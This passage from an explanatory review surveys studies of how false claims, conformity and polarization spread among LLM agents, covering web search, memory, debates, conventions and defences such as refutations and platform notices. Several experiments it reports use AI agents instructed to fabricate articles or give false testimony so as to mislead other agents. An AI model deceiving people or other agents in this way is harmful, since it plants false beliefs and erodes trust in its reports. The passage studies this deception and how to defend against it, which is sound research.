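These results are consistent with the loop of hearing, storing, retrieving and restating, but don't show that the loop caused them. Yu and colleagues tested which channels mattered by switching them on and off in the fully connected network with Qwen3-8B.

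| Channels available | Acceptance (%) | Claims that all five accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| Conversation only | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| Conversation and memory | 29.8 | 24.4 |
| Web search only | 85.0 | 84.8 |
| Web search and memory | 86.0 | 84.6 |
| Web search and conversation | 88.2 | 87.6 |
| All three | 84.4 | 81.7 |

Web search accounted for almost all of the effect. When the agents could search but could neither talk nor remember, all five accepted 84.8% of the claims. They ran on the same model and typed the same query, so they read the same three excerpts and came to the same conclusion. This kind of agreement doesn't require honest agents to pass claims to one another.

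The web could still carry an echo, because honest agents' articles end up on it. The researchers tested this by stopping honest agents from publishing, and acceptance fell only from 84.4% to 83.1%. When they instead let honest agents, including doubters, publish articles, acceptance fell to 80.4%.

In a further test, one fabricated page was usually enough to make Qwen3-8B accept a claim, which explains why the loop added so little. The researchers showed the model ten search results at once and varied how many were fabricated. It accepted 88.1% of the claims when one result was fabricated and at least 98.0% when five or more were.

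Echo effects may have more opportunity to sway more cautious models. In round 1 of a run with Claude Sonnet 5, an agent considering the claim about Amazon's Project Bindweed noticed that only one article named the division, and it stayed uncertain. In round 2 its search returned two such articles, both written inside the simulation, and it accepted the claim because "two independent sources" now confirmed it. It then published its own article repeating this. In a run with GPT-5.5 about the Rowan wristband, an agent that had asked for independent evidence accepted the claim when its search returned three articles, one by the fabricator and two by fellow honest agents.

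Both agents counted restatements of one claim as separate confirmation, which is the central error in an echo effect. But these are two selected examples, and Yu and colleagues ran the publishing test only on Qwen3-8B, which seldom waited for a second source. It is unclear whether the honest agents' articles matter more for GPT-5.5 or Claude than for Qwen3-8B. The fabricator also publishes in every round, so it can supply a second "independent" source by itself.

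### After the fabricator leaves

In another test the fabricator stopped acting after round 4, but its articles stayed on the web and the honest agents kept their memories. Acceptance of its false claims changed by at most 0.8 percentage points from round 5 to round 10 for both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B at every level of plausibility. In runs where the fabricator stayed to the end, final acceptance was at most 2.6 points higher.

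The claim therefore persisted after the fabricator left, but the test doesn't show why, because the fabricated pages, the memories and the honest agents' messages all remained in place. The memory-only row in the table above doesn't settle the question either. Those agents received neither messages nor search results, so their memories held nothing about the claim, and their 6.6% acceptance is close to Qwen3-8B's rate when asked alone. Since web search without memory keeps acceptance at 85.0%, the pages alone could probably have sustained the belief in Qwen3-8B. Deleting either the pages or the memories when the fabricator left would separate their effects.

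The agents may also have been repeating an answer more than holding a belief. In round 10, an agent got the same question as in round 5, with mostly the same articles, and gave the same reply.

An experiment in which agents had no web access or lasting memory found a similar result. Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, gave five agents a puzzle that none could solve alone. In one story, Amelia moves a turnip from the green pantry to a blue box, Hannah moves it to a green bottle, and Lucas moves it back to the pantry. Each agent sees only part of this, but together they can work out where the turnip ended up. The agents wrote testimonies, held three rounds of public discussion and voted. The researchers ran 120 such stories with each of three models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, and counted a majority when at least three of the four agents other than the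 key witness agreed.

When all five agents were honest, the majority found the right place in 72.5% of runs. When the key witness lied, that fell to 14.17%. About half of the failed groups settled on the false location, and the rest reached no agreement. Another agent who had seen the final move still told the truth, and the others mentioned his testimony about as often as the liar's. But 70.7% of their statements endorsed the false location and 25.4% endorsed the true one.

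Some of this trust was reasonable. In a third of the stories, the liar adds a move that never happened, and this kind of lie did the most damage. For example, Hannah would agree that Lucas put the turnip in the pantry but say that it later went back to the bottle. Their accounts are compatible, so an agent who believes both should conclude that the turnip is in the bottle.

In runs with GPT-5.5, Yan and colleagues then had the key witness leave after testifying. When she left without saying anything useful, the other four still found the truth in 93 of 120 stories, so they didn't need her. When she left after giving the false testimony, they found it in 37, close to the result when she stayed and kept arguing. In the final round, honest agents still referred to her testimony 273 times, and 197 of these references endorsed its conclusion.

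The researchers also traced how many steps separated each reference from the original testimony. A reference to the testimony itself has order 1, a reference to a message that cites the testimony has order 2, and so on. By the last round, the average order was 2.66 for agents whose evidence came only from the lie and 1.33 for agents whose evidence came only from the truthful witness. Honest agents were passing the lie along to one another in longer chains. Even so, 85% of the gap between the honest and deceived groups was already present in the agents' private judgements after they read the testimonies and before the discussion began. As in Yu's network, most of the harm came from the first exposure, and repetition added to it.

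### Rumours in larger networks

In *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents*, Hu, Liakopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested how four rumours spread through networks of 100 to 168 GPT-4o mini agents, which resemble a society more than groups of five or six do. At each of 500 steps, one agent read the posts it could see, wrote a post for its friends and updated its belief in every rumour.

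Rumours reached between 0% and 83% of agents, depending on the rumour, the network and the personas. Most agents dismissed the rumours that the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu was still alive and that real people secretly play the part of language models. More agents believed that a dinosaur was living in Yellowstone and that three ales a day cure cancer. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned enough history and engineering in training to reject the first two, though they could not check this. All four rumours spread widely when they started with the best-connected agents and those agents also posted most often. Some agents that had accepted a rumour later rejected it after reading other posts. This hardly happened in Yu's network once the fabricator had gone.

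Rumours spread least in a network copied from Facebook. It was the densest, and the researchers argue that its agents met a wider range of views. But it also had 168 agents, while the artificial networks had 100. Every network ran for 500 steps, so agents in the Facebook network got about three turns each instead of five. Because the number of believers grew almost in proportion to time, having fewer turns could account for part of the difference. The researchers also specified in each persona how willing the agent was to accept rumours, so some of the variation came from these settings.

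*RumorSphere* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) simulates up to a million agents by using a language model for only a few of them, mainly those whose neighbours disagree with them and with one another. In one case study, an agent called Alex at first disbelieves the allegation of forced labour in Xinjiang's cotton industry, which the paper treats as a rumour. Alex's memory fills with messages from neighbours who believe it. By step 7 Alex is uncertain, and by step 12 it is convinced and posts the claim itself. The researchers attribute this to social pressure in a close community. There is substantial evidence for the allegation, so the example shows how neighbours can change an agent's mind, but not how agents come to believe something false.

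All the other agents in RumorSphere follow a formula. Each holds an opinion between −1 (disbelief) and 1 (belief) and moves part of the way towards any neighbour whose opinion is close enough to its own. Suppose an agent at 0.4 moves half the distance each time it hears from a neighbour who stays at 0.8. Its opinion goes to 0.6, then 0.7, then 0.75, although the neighbour has only repeated one opinion. The formula therefore builds in persuasion bias. The simulation matched the course of opinion in real tweets better than most of the earlier models the researchers compared, but it can't be independent evidence that repetition persuades agents, because the formula guarantees that effect for nearly all of them.

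Liu, Le and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *MOSAIC*, a simulation that started with 50 agents on a site modelled on X. They showed the agents real news mixed with false stories catalogued by the rating company NewsGuard. Agents could like, share, comment on or ignore each story. A well-known 2018 study by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral found that false news travelled faster and further than true news among people. The agents showed the reverse pattern, even with no moderation.

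Real stories outnumbered false ones nine to one, so they would have drawn more reactions in total even if agents had treated both kinds alike. But they also drew more reactions per post. Without moderation, agents running GPT-4o gave each real story an average of 0.8 reactions and each false one 0.2. The averages were 3.0 and 0.9 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 17.1 and 3.5 for DeepSeek-V3. The researchers suggest that the models pass over stories they are unsure about, and that safety training makes them reluctant to share doubtful content. The two sets of stories also differed in more than accuracy. The false ones came from a collection of widespread misinformation up to December 2024, while the real ones were mostly non-political articles from early 2025.

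Ignoring a story is also different from rejecting it. MOSAIC's agents scrolled past false news that nobody asked them about, while Yu's agents had to take a position on one claim in every round, with supporting pages in front of them. The same model could decline to share a doubtful story but accept it when a search returns it as a source.

### When honest agents start with bad information

A false claim can enter a group without anyone lying, as when an agent believes a mistaken web page and repeats it. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied this with questions on common sense, moral judgement and general knowledge. They gave some agents a short passage that pointed to a wrong answer, but did not instruct any agent to deceive.

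A single agent that read such a passage lost between 12 and 43 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model and the task. Passages that were false but irrelevant to the question rarely did much harm. Rumours, propaganda and plain false statements misled the models to a similar degree.

The researchers then had three agents running on the same model debate, and gave the misleading passage to none, one, two or all of them. For each case, they also took a majority vote of three separate answers from the same model, with the passage given to the same number of copies but no discussion. Comparing the two results shows whether the agents corrected one another or those that hadn't seen the passage merely outnumbered those that had.

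When one of the three agents was misled, the group often got the right answer because the majority outvoted that agent, but debate never did significantly better than a simple vote. On the moral questions, debate did 7 to 12 points worse than the vote for all three models because the misled agent persuaded some of the others. In debates among five agents, only 10% to 36% of the misled agents that started out wrong ended with the right answer.

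When most of the agents were misled, debate beat the simple vote by up to 24 points for two of the three models. But when all three agents had read the false passage, they still ended 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had not read it.

The misled agent had more chances to spread its answer because it disagreed with its peers far more often than other agents did. In a disagreement, its peers adopted its answer no more often than they adopted any other dissenter's. They adopted the misled agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first.

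A majority can correct an error if its members already know the answer and nobody has misled them. Most agents in Becker's debates met both conditions. In Yan's puzzles, however, more than 75% of the votes before any testimony were for "unknown", and in Yu's network no honest agent could know anything about a made-up wristband. Yu's impossible claims failed the second condition, because every honest agent read the false articles itself and no unexposed majority was left to outvote the others.

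### Warnings and corrections

Yu and colleagues tried four defences in the fully connected network with Qwen3-8B, where the fabricator left after round 4. Two ran from the start, and the other two began after round 5, when most agents already believed the claim.

| Defence | Acceptance (%) | Claims that all five accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 81.5 |
| Reminder to judge independently and assess information | 79.7 | 76.3 |
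| "Official source" label on the original web pages | 83.4 | 80.0 |
| One article refuting the claim, added to the web | 57.1 | 53.0 |
| Platform notice to every honest agent that the claim is false | 27.8 | 10.9 |

The labels marked the background pages as official, but those pages never mentioned the invented thing and so could not contradict the claim. The refutation was much more effective, even though it had to compete with other articles for the three pages an agent's search returned. By the end of round 5 the fabricator had written five articles, and the honest agents could have written up to 25 more.

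The platform notice worked best, but more than a quarter of the honest agents still accepted the claim after reading that a review had found it false. Every claim was false, so an agent that rejected everything would have scored perfectly, as with the MANBENCH prompts. A notice calling a true claim false might have persuaded agents just as well, but the researchers did not test one. A platform also has to identify each false claim before it can send a notice about it.

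Becker and colleagues did check what a warning does to true information. They added one sentence to the prompt saying that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read a false passage, the warning raised accuracy for eight of the nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points when the agents voted. When the passage was true, or there was none, accuracy didn't change significantly. The warning probably worked better than Yu's reminder because these agents could fall back on their own knowledge. Becker and colleagues also tested a separate agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote, after the other agents had stated their answers. It didn't help, and on the moral questions it lowered accuracy for two of the three models.

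In the RumorSphere simulation, Liu, Liu and colleagues found that early corrections worked better than late ones, and repeated corrections better than single ones. Repeated messages from well-connected opinion leaders worked best. These results have the same weakness as the simulation's findings on rumours, because the formula that makes repeated rumours persuasive does the same for repeated corrections.

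Outsiders who don't know the answer can still help keep a group from accepting a false claim. Yan and colleagues added three observers who had seen none of the events to the groups that contained a liar, and the number of groups that settled on the false location fell by 90%. The number that found the true location also fell. The observers mentioned both testimonies but seldom endorsed either, so they mostly turned wrong answers into undecided ones.

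MOSAIC tested fact-checkers that often judged true posts to be false. In runs with GPT-4o, a separate language model reviewed five posts at each step without web access, and only 21.9% of the posts it judged false were actually false. Reviewing ten posts with web search raised that share to 51.4% and caught 90.0% of the false stories. Combining the checker with notes that the agents wrote and rated themselves raised the share to 73.7%, but this version caught only 56.0% of the false stories.

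## Why a population of agents comes to share one opinion

The agents that Yu and colleagues limited to web search agreed without persuading one another, because they ran on the same model and read the same pages. Agents in a larger population can also agree without persuasion, because those that run on one model share what it learned in training and may lean the same way before they meet. A persona can hide this shared leaning until the agents start to answer as the model would.

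Agents may also conform to what others say, or their memory may compress repeated exposure into a firmer view. After a dozen messages in favour of a plan, some of them repeating others, the program might store "Everyone in town supports the plan", which is a stronger claim than any of the messages contained.

The final count of opinions can look the same in all these cases, so a researcher needs a separate experiment to isolate each cause.

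| Cause | What to change | What to keep the same | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting views | Stop the agents from meeting, and ask each one repeatedly | Model, personas and questions | Opinions converge anyway |
| Conformity | How many others hold each opinion | Model and question, with no memory | The answer follows the majority |
| Memory | How the program stores what an agent hears | The messages and their order | Opinions are firmer with one kind of memory |

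The memory experiment is the hardest to run because agents with different memories soon write different messages, and from then on they no longer receive the same messages. A researcher could avoid this by recording the messages from one run and replaying them to agents with different memories.

### Averaging opinions

A standard model of conformity comes from Morris DeGroot's 1974 paper *Reaching a Consensus*. Each person's opinion is a number, and each person assigns everybody's opinion, including their own, a fixed weight, with their weights adding up to 1. In every round, everyone replaces their opinion with the weighted average of all the opinions. The earlier example of persuasion bias, in which Ruth, Omar and Pia guessed the age of a bakery, used this rule with equal weights.

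Suppose the three now rate a plan to close the high street to cars, from 0 (against) to 100 (for). Ruth starts at 80, Omar at 40 and Pia at 20, and they weight one another as follows.

| | Weight on Ruth | Weight on Omar | Weight on Pia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Omar | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Pia | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

After one round, Omar's opinion is 0.4 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 + 0.2 × 20 = 52.

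| Round | Ruth | Omar | Pia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| 1 | 72 | 52 | 28 |
| 2 | 68 | 55.2 | 37.6 |
| 3 | 65.4 | 56.8 | 44.6 |
| 10 | 60.4 | 59.8 | 58.9 |
| Eventually | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Ruth, Omar and Pia's starting opinions averaged 46.7, but they settle on 60 because Ruth's opinion counts for 4/7 of the result, Omar's for 2/7 and Pia's for 1/7. Each person's share is the sum of their listeners' shares, each multiplied by the weight that listener gives them. For Ruth, who also listens to herself, this is 4/7 × 0.8 + 2/7 × 0.4 = 4/7. She has the most influence mainly because she hardly listens to anyone else.

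A group that follows this rule always reaches a single opinion if everyone hears everyone else at least indirectly and each person gives their own view some weight. It can stay divided if some members never listen to the rest. In bounded-confidence models, such as the formula in the RumorSphere simulation, people ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own, so a group can split into camps.

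Averaging also cannot take a group outside the range of its starting opinions. If Ruth, Omar and Pia all start at 80, they stay at 80 however long they talk. Language-model agents can leave that range because they bring their own knowledge and leanings to the conversation. Agents in averaging models also exchange only numbers, and *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that these models don't represent the meaning of a message or any reasoning about it.

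### Drift towards the model's own view

In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (2023), an early study with language models, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues had ten agents discuss questions with a known answer, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy. The agents ran on a version of gpt-3.5-turbo, and each had a persona with an age, a job, a political leaning and a starting opinion. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet and another read it and reacted. A separate model converted the reaction into a score from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

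The researchers presented each of 15 topics as a true statement in some runs and as a false one in others. They measured the average and the diversity (standard deviation) of the ten agents' final opinions. At the start, the average was 0 and the diversity was 1.49. In some runs they told the agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports one's beliefs and discount the rest. The strong version of the instruction was to "completely dismiss information that contradicts your beliefs".

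| Statement | Confirmation bias | Average opinion | Diversity, full record as memory | Diversity, rewritten summary as memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | None | −1.33 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| False | Weak | −0.96 | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| False | Strong | −0.90 | 1.24 | 1.33 |
| True | None | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| True | Weak | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.23 |
| True | Strong | −0.10 | 1.52 | 1.65 |

(The average opinions are for agents that kept a full record.)

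Without the instruction, the agents drifted towards the truth and lost more than half of their diversity of opinion. To test whether conversation caused this, Chuang and colleagues gave agents the same personas and starting opinions but didn't let them talk to one another, and asked each for its opinion ten times. The answers still tended to move towards the truth, so conversation wasn't necessary for the drift, though it may have added to it.

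The runs with lopsided starts also rule out simple averaging. When all ten agents began strongly convinced that global warming was a hoax, they ended at an average of −1.3, firmly rejecting the idea, whereas under DeGroot's averaging rule their opinions would not have changed.

However, the agents drifted only part of the way towards the truth. When all ten began by strongly rejecting the true statement that the planet is warming, they moved only from −2 to −1.2 and remained wrong. The researchers suggest that training teaches models to refute false statements more readily than to endorse true ones. They found the same overall patterns with GPT-4, with the open model Vicuna-33B and with 20 agents, but all of these models are now old. Every topic had a settled answer, so the study doesn't show where agents would drift on a question of values.

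With strong confirmation bias, opinions stayed about as diverse as they were at the start when the statement was true, and nearly as diverse when it was false. This matches older simulations that used equations, but it is not surprising, because the agents were told to ignore opposing arguments. The result does show that one sentence in the prompt can determine whether a simulated group converges.

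### Settling on a convention

If a question has no right answer, agents can't agree on it just because the model knows the answer. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used the naming game, in which players try to choose the same arbitrary name. Each round paired two of 24 agents at random, and each agent chose one of ten letters. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five rounds, including both players' choices. The prompt never mentioned a wider population, so the agents had a reason to match their current partner but no reason to seek a letter that the whole population would share.

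The populations nevertheless settled on one letter. Those running Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by round 15, and those running Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 agents also converged, as did populations that could choose from all 26 letters.

Some letters won far more often than chance would predict, partly because individual agents preferred them. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A on their first move, and the population always settled on it. But in the ten-letter game, which left out A, populations of Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still favoured particular letters, even though the agents showed no significant preference on their first move.

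To find out why, the researchers reduced the choice to two letters. In one example, with M and Q, agents again showed no clear preference at first. An agent kept its letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. A preference for M appeared in the third round. After two mismatches in a particular order, an agent chose M 84.8% of the time. After the same history with the two letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Because of this asymmetry, agents matched on M more often, which strengthened their preference for it.

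The example shows a weakness in the no-interaction test that Chuang and colleagues used. Agents that share a model start with similar views and also react to past events in similar ways, but questioning each agent alone reveals only the starting views. To detect a bias in how agents react, a researcher has to show a single agent mirrored histories and compare its answers.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested whether a minority could overturn a convention. Once a population had settled on a letter, they added agents that always chose the other one. The population remained mixed until the minority reached a critical size, at which point everyone switched. Overturning a letter that the model tended to favour took a larger minority than overturning its rival. In similar experiments on people, the critical size was about 25% of the group, and theoretical estimates range from 10% to 40%. *Indirect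 tipping* (2026) simulated populations of 100 to 10,000 agents and found that, as the population grows, the outcome depends less on chance and the critical size approaches the value predicted by a theory in which each agent responds to the population average.

Unlike a belief, a convention cannot be false. The agents scored points for matching their partners, so following them was the right choice whichever letter they used.

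### Conformity against the model's own leaning

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, removed both the reward for agreeing and the memory. (Giordano De Marzo is not the Peter DeMarzo of the persuasion-bias model.) A population of 50 agents, all running on the same model, chose between two opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". At each step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the other 49 agents' opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent did not see any arguments or its own previous answer. The researchers tested 100 pairs of opinions on each of nine models.

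They summarised the state of a group by one number:

m = (agents that support A − agents that support B) ÷ all agents

This is 1 if everyone supports A, −1 if everyone supports B and 0 if the group is evenly split. For almost every model and pair, the chance that an agent chose A followed the same S-shaped curve:

P(m) = ½ × {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The standard function tanh rises from −1 to 1. β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning, which is positive if it favours A. The table gives values of the curve for an agent that leans slightly towards A (β = 2, h = 0.1).

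| Share of the group that supports A | m | Chance that the next agent chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | 6% |
| 30% | −0.4 | 23% |
| 40% | −0.2 | 40% |
| 50% | 0 | 60% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 88% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 97% |

If A starts with 50% support, the next agent chooses it 60% of the time, so support for A tends to grow until nearly everyone holds it. If A starts with 30%, the next agent chooses it only 23% of the time, and support shrinks to about 3%. The tipping point is close to 40%. A group can therefore settle almost unanimously on B even though each member would lean towards A if the group were evenly split.

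Groups can become trapped like this only if β is greater than 1 and the leaning is small enough:

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × arctanh √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2 the limit on h is about 0.27, so with h = 0.3 the group would return to A from any starting point. The condition comes from the Curie–Weiss model in physics, which describes how the particles in a magnet line up with one another.

The simulations matched the formula. Agents on the open model Gemma 3 27B preferred "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification" when the group started evenly split. When 70% started with biological sex classification, some runs ended with nearly everyone on that side and others with nearly everyone on the opposite side. When 90% started with it, almost all runs stayed there. Agents on the same model always moved to renewable energy, whatever the starting split, and agents on Llama 3.1 8B always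 returned to gender self-identification. Of the 100 pairs, more than 60% met the condition for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

#### Persistence without memory

De Marzo and colleagues then added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. Adding 35 of them to the group of 50 moved the Gemma population to the other side of the gender question, and it stayed there after they were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. For some other pairs, a stubborn group less than a tenth the size of the population was enough.

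In Yu's experiment, false beliefs also outlasted the fabricator, but there the false articles and the agents' memories remained. Here only the current list of opinions remained. Each agent that consulted it found a majority that the stubborn agents had created, and each agent's opinion gave the others a reason for theirs. The majority's influence also grows with its size, unlike in the cascade model of 1992.

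#### What the result depends on

The researchers call a trapped group "misaligned" because it holds the opposite view to the one it would reach from an even split. The group is not necessarily wrong or harmful, since the researchers' pairs of opposing views include pizza and pasta.

The test also gives agents little to go on except the list. They see no evidence, and the models ran with either no step-by-step reasoning or as little as possible. De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models in the same family tended to follow the majority more closely, though the difference was large only for Qwen2.5. In the repeat of Music Lab, Hashemi and colleagues found that more capable models and reasoning models herded less. The lack of other information may explain this apparent conflict. The agents in Music Lab could read a song's lyrics, so a better model could judge the song itself, but when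 the list is the only information, a better model may just be better at reading the list.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) makes a similar argument about earlier work by De Marzo, Claudio Castellano and David Garcia, which found that groups above a certain size fail to reach consensus. The limit was about 50 agents for Llama 3 70B and at least 1,000 for more capable models. According to the newer paper, this limit comes from how well a model can spot a narrow majority in a long list of names. Models recognised a strong majority, such as 75% to 25%, in lists of any length. If so, β partly measures the ability to count, and giving agents the totals instead of a list of names could change β.

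De Marzo and colleagues found that the curve kept its shape at three temperature settings, with five wordings of the prompt and in groups of 20 to 500 agents. The values of β and h shifted with the wording, so a pair that could trap a group under one prompt might not under another. The models also tended to lean the same way, most strongly within a family such as Gemma. Mixing models in a population might therefore reduce the shared bias but probably would not remove it.

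### Memory and groups that split

Conformity does not always end in consensus. If agents hear mainly from those who already agree with them, they can form camps that are uniform inside and far apart from each other. Measuring this requires more than the average opinion. Three common measures are:

- **Polarization:** the variance of opinions across the whole group. It is 0 when everyone agrees.
- **Neighbour correlation index (NCI):** the correlation between each agent's opinion and the opinions of its neighbours in the network. It is 1 if neighbours always match, and negative if they tend to disagree.
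- **Global disagreement:** the average gap between neighbours' opinions, adjusted for how many neighbours each agent has.

Suppose that Ruth and Omar are friends, Pia and Lars are friends, and opinions run from −2 to 2.

| Outcome | Ruth, Omar | Pia, Lars | Polarization | NCI | Average gap between friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Two camps | 2, 2 | −2, −2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
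| Divided friends | 2, −2 | 2, −2 | 4 | −1 | 4 |

The two camps form an echo chamber, with high polarization, a high NCI and little disagreement between friends. Someone who asked only Ruth and Omar would conclude that the town had reached consensus.

Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) tested how memory affects this outcome in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*. The EASE framework divides a simulation into environment, agents, simulation engine and evaluation, so researchers can change one part and keep the rest. The team rebuilt an earlier simulation of echo chambers by Chenxi Wang and colleagues, moved it to a site modelled on Twitter, and asked the agents for their opinions after they had posted, replied, reposted and liked.

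The original simulation's agents had a consolidating memory, in which the model summarised recent events into a short-term memory and then merged the summary into a long-term one. The replacement agents had a simpler memory, and they observed, stored and acted without these steps. In half the conditions, the prompt also reminded agents of the opinion they had last reported. Each condition had five runs, and every run started with a polarization of 2.13 and an NCI of about −0.20. Volatility is the average change in an agent's opinion at each step.

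| Model | Memory | Reminder of own opinion | Polarization | NCI | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Consolidating | Yes | 2.990 | 0.411 | 0.100 |
| GPT-4o mini | Consolidating | No | 2.695 | 0.295 | 0.238 |
| GPT-4o mini | Simple | Yes | 2.641 | 0.193 | 0.124 |
| GPT-4o mini | Simple | No | 2.391 | 0.120 | 0.195 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Consolidating | Yes | 2.605 | −0.110 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Consolidating | No | 2.485 | −0.114 | 0.501 |
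| Qwen3.5-4B | Simple | Yes | 2.437 | 0.034 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Simple | No | 2.298 | 0.033 | 0.070 |

Polarization rose in every condition, so none of these populations moved towards a single opinion. With GPT-4o mini, the consolidating memory made the camps more distinct. Removing the reminder weakened the camps under both kinds of memory and made opinions less stable, which suggests that agents were anchoring on their own earlier answers. The reminder is similar to an agent in Smallville rereading its own reflections, which gives it a reason to reach the same conclusions again.

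Sarangi and colleagues suggest that consolidation compresses an agent's repeated exposures into a coherent story about itself, which makes its later opinions more consistent and more extreme. They did not test this mechanism. The two kinds of memory differ in several ways, and the agents also wrote different posts, so their neighbours read different things. Showing both kinds of agent the same fixed set of messages would separate the effect of memory from the effect of what the agents read.

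The base model mattered as much as the memory. With Qwen3.5-4B, opinions spread out, but neighbours did not come to agree. Under the consolidating memory and the reminder, the average gap between neighbours grew from about 2.59 to 2.84 with Qwen but shrank to 2.30 with GPT-4o mini. The reminder also affected the stability of Qwen's opinions much more with consolidating memory than with simple memory.

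Similarly, Chuang and colleagues found that opinions stayed more diverse in all six of their conditions when agents kept a rewritten summary rather than a full record, though most of the differences were small. So neither study supports the idea that compressed memory brings a whole population to one opinion. Compression seems to make agents keep the views they already have, and those views match their neighbours' only if the neighbours were a steady source of them.

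What agents read can matter more than how they store it. In the rebuilt version of the original simulation, Sarangi and colleagues varied which neighbours' views each agent saw. Final polarization was 2.72 when the neighbours held similar views, 2.43 when they were chosen at random, and 1.80 when they held opposing views. Opposing views left the population less divided than at the start. But the correlation between neighbours did not fall, so a less divided population can still contain groups of neighbours who agree with one another.

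### How far to trust the simulations

These experiments show how particular programs behave. Applying them to people, or to other populations of agents, requires more evidence.

In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) used 12 models to repeat an experiment originally run on 341 people. Each person had rated a political statement from 0 to 4, seen other people's ratings, and been free to change their own. The researchers gave each model a participant's demographic details and personality scores, then showed it the same statement and peer ratings. This produced 1,023 cases per model, minus a few failed answers.

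One study measured social influence as the correlation between the gap from a participant's rating to the peers' average and the change in that participant's rating. The correlation was about 0.32 for people and higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight. It averaged 0.47 for models without reasoning and 0.37 for models with it. The exception was the small model Qwen3 4B, at −0.02. The models also changed their ratings more than people did.

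Two features of the method may exaggerate the gap. The prompt told the models to consider their neighbours' opinions and give a reason "explaining your update", which assumes that they would update. The starting rating is also part of both variables in the correlation, so even a careless second answer would make the correlation positive. The comparison covered only open models, with short personas and statements on immigration and oil.

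The study also asked participants whom they wanted to follow. People chose peers whose ratings differed from their own by 0.95 points on average, compared with 1.14 points for the models, although two of the Llama models chose closer peers than people did. If agents seek out like-minded peers less than people do, simulations may underestimate how much people sort themselves into groups that agree, and overestimate how readily they conform to a majority.

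Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) examine a different problem in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. A robustness audit repeats a simulation with reasonable changes to its design to see whether the conclusion holds. In one test, pairs of agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The agents' persona told them to maximise their own payoff. With GPT-5.2, writing this persona as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph reduced cooperation by 76 percentage points, although the content was the same. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so a researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have missed the problem.

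The second test was about echo chambers. A hundred agents on a network spent 15 rounds discussing whether governments should regulate advanced AI, with 30 runs for each condition. Every agent's stance was fixed. The researchers measured the share of interactions between agents with the same stance, and stance assortativity, which is high when agents interact mostly with others who share their stance.

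| Change to the simulation | Stance assortativity | Share of interactions within a stance |
|---|---|---|
| Three starting networks, from least to most sorted by stance | 0.142, 0.247, 0.287 | 46%, 54%, 54% |
| Posts shown to each agent raised from 5 to 10 | 0.247 to 0.277 | 54% to 57% |
| Length of the memory window | No significant change | No significant change |
| How often agents are active | No significant change | No significant change |

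The interactions thus came to look like an echo chamber although no agent's opinion could change. An analyst who saw only who replied to whom might conclude that the agents had persuaded one another, when a small difference in the starting network had caused most of the pattern. Because the opinions were fixed, the test also can't show whether a longer memory firms them up, so this result doesn't contradict the one from EASE.

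Ye and colleagues argue that stronger claims need stronger audits. Generating a hypothesis needs the least evidence, explaining a mechanism needs more, and advising on policy needs the most. By this standard, De Marzo and colleagues have good support for the general pattern of conformity, which they found across models, prompts and group sizes, but less support for any list of opinions that can be manipulated. EASE's finding on memory comes from one scenario and two models, and Sarangi and colleagues present their case studies as demonstrations, not as firm claims about polarization.

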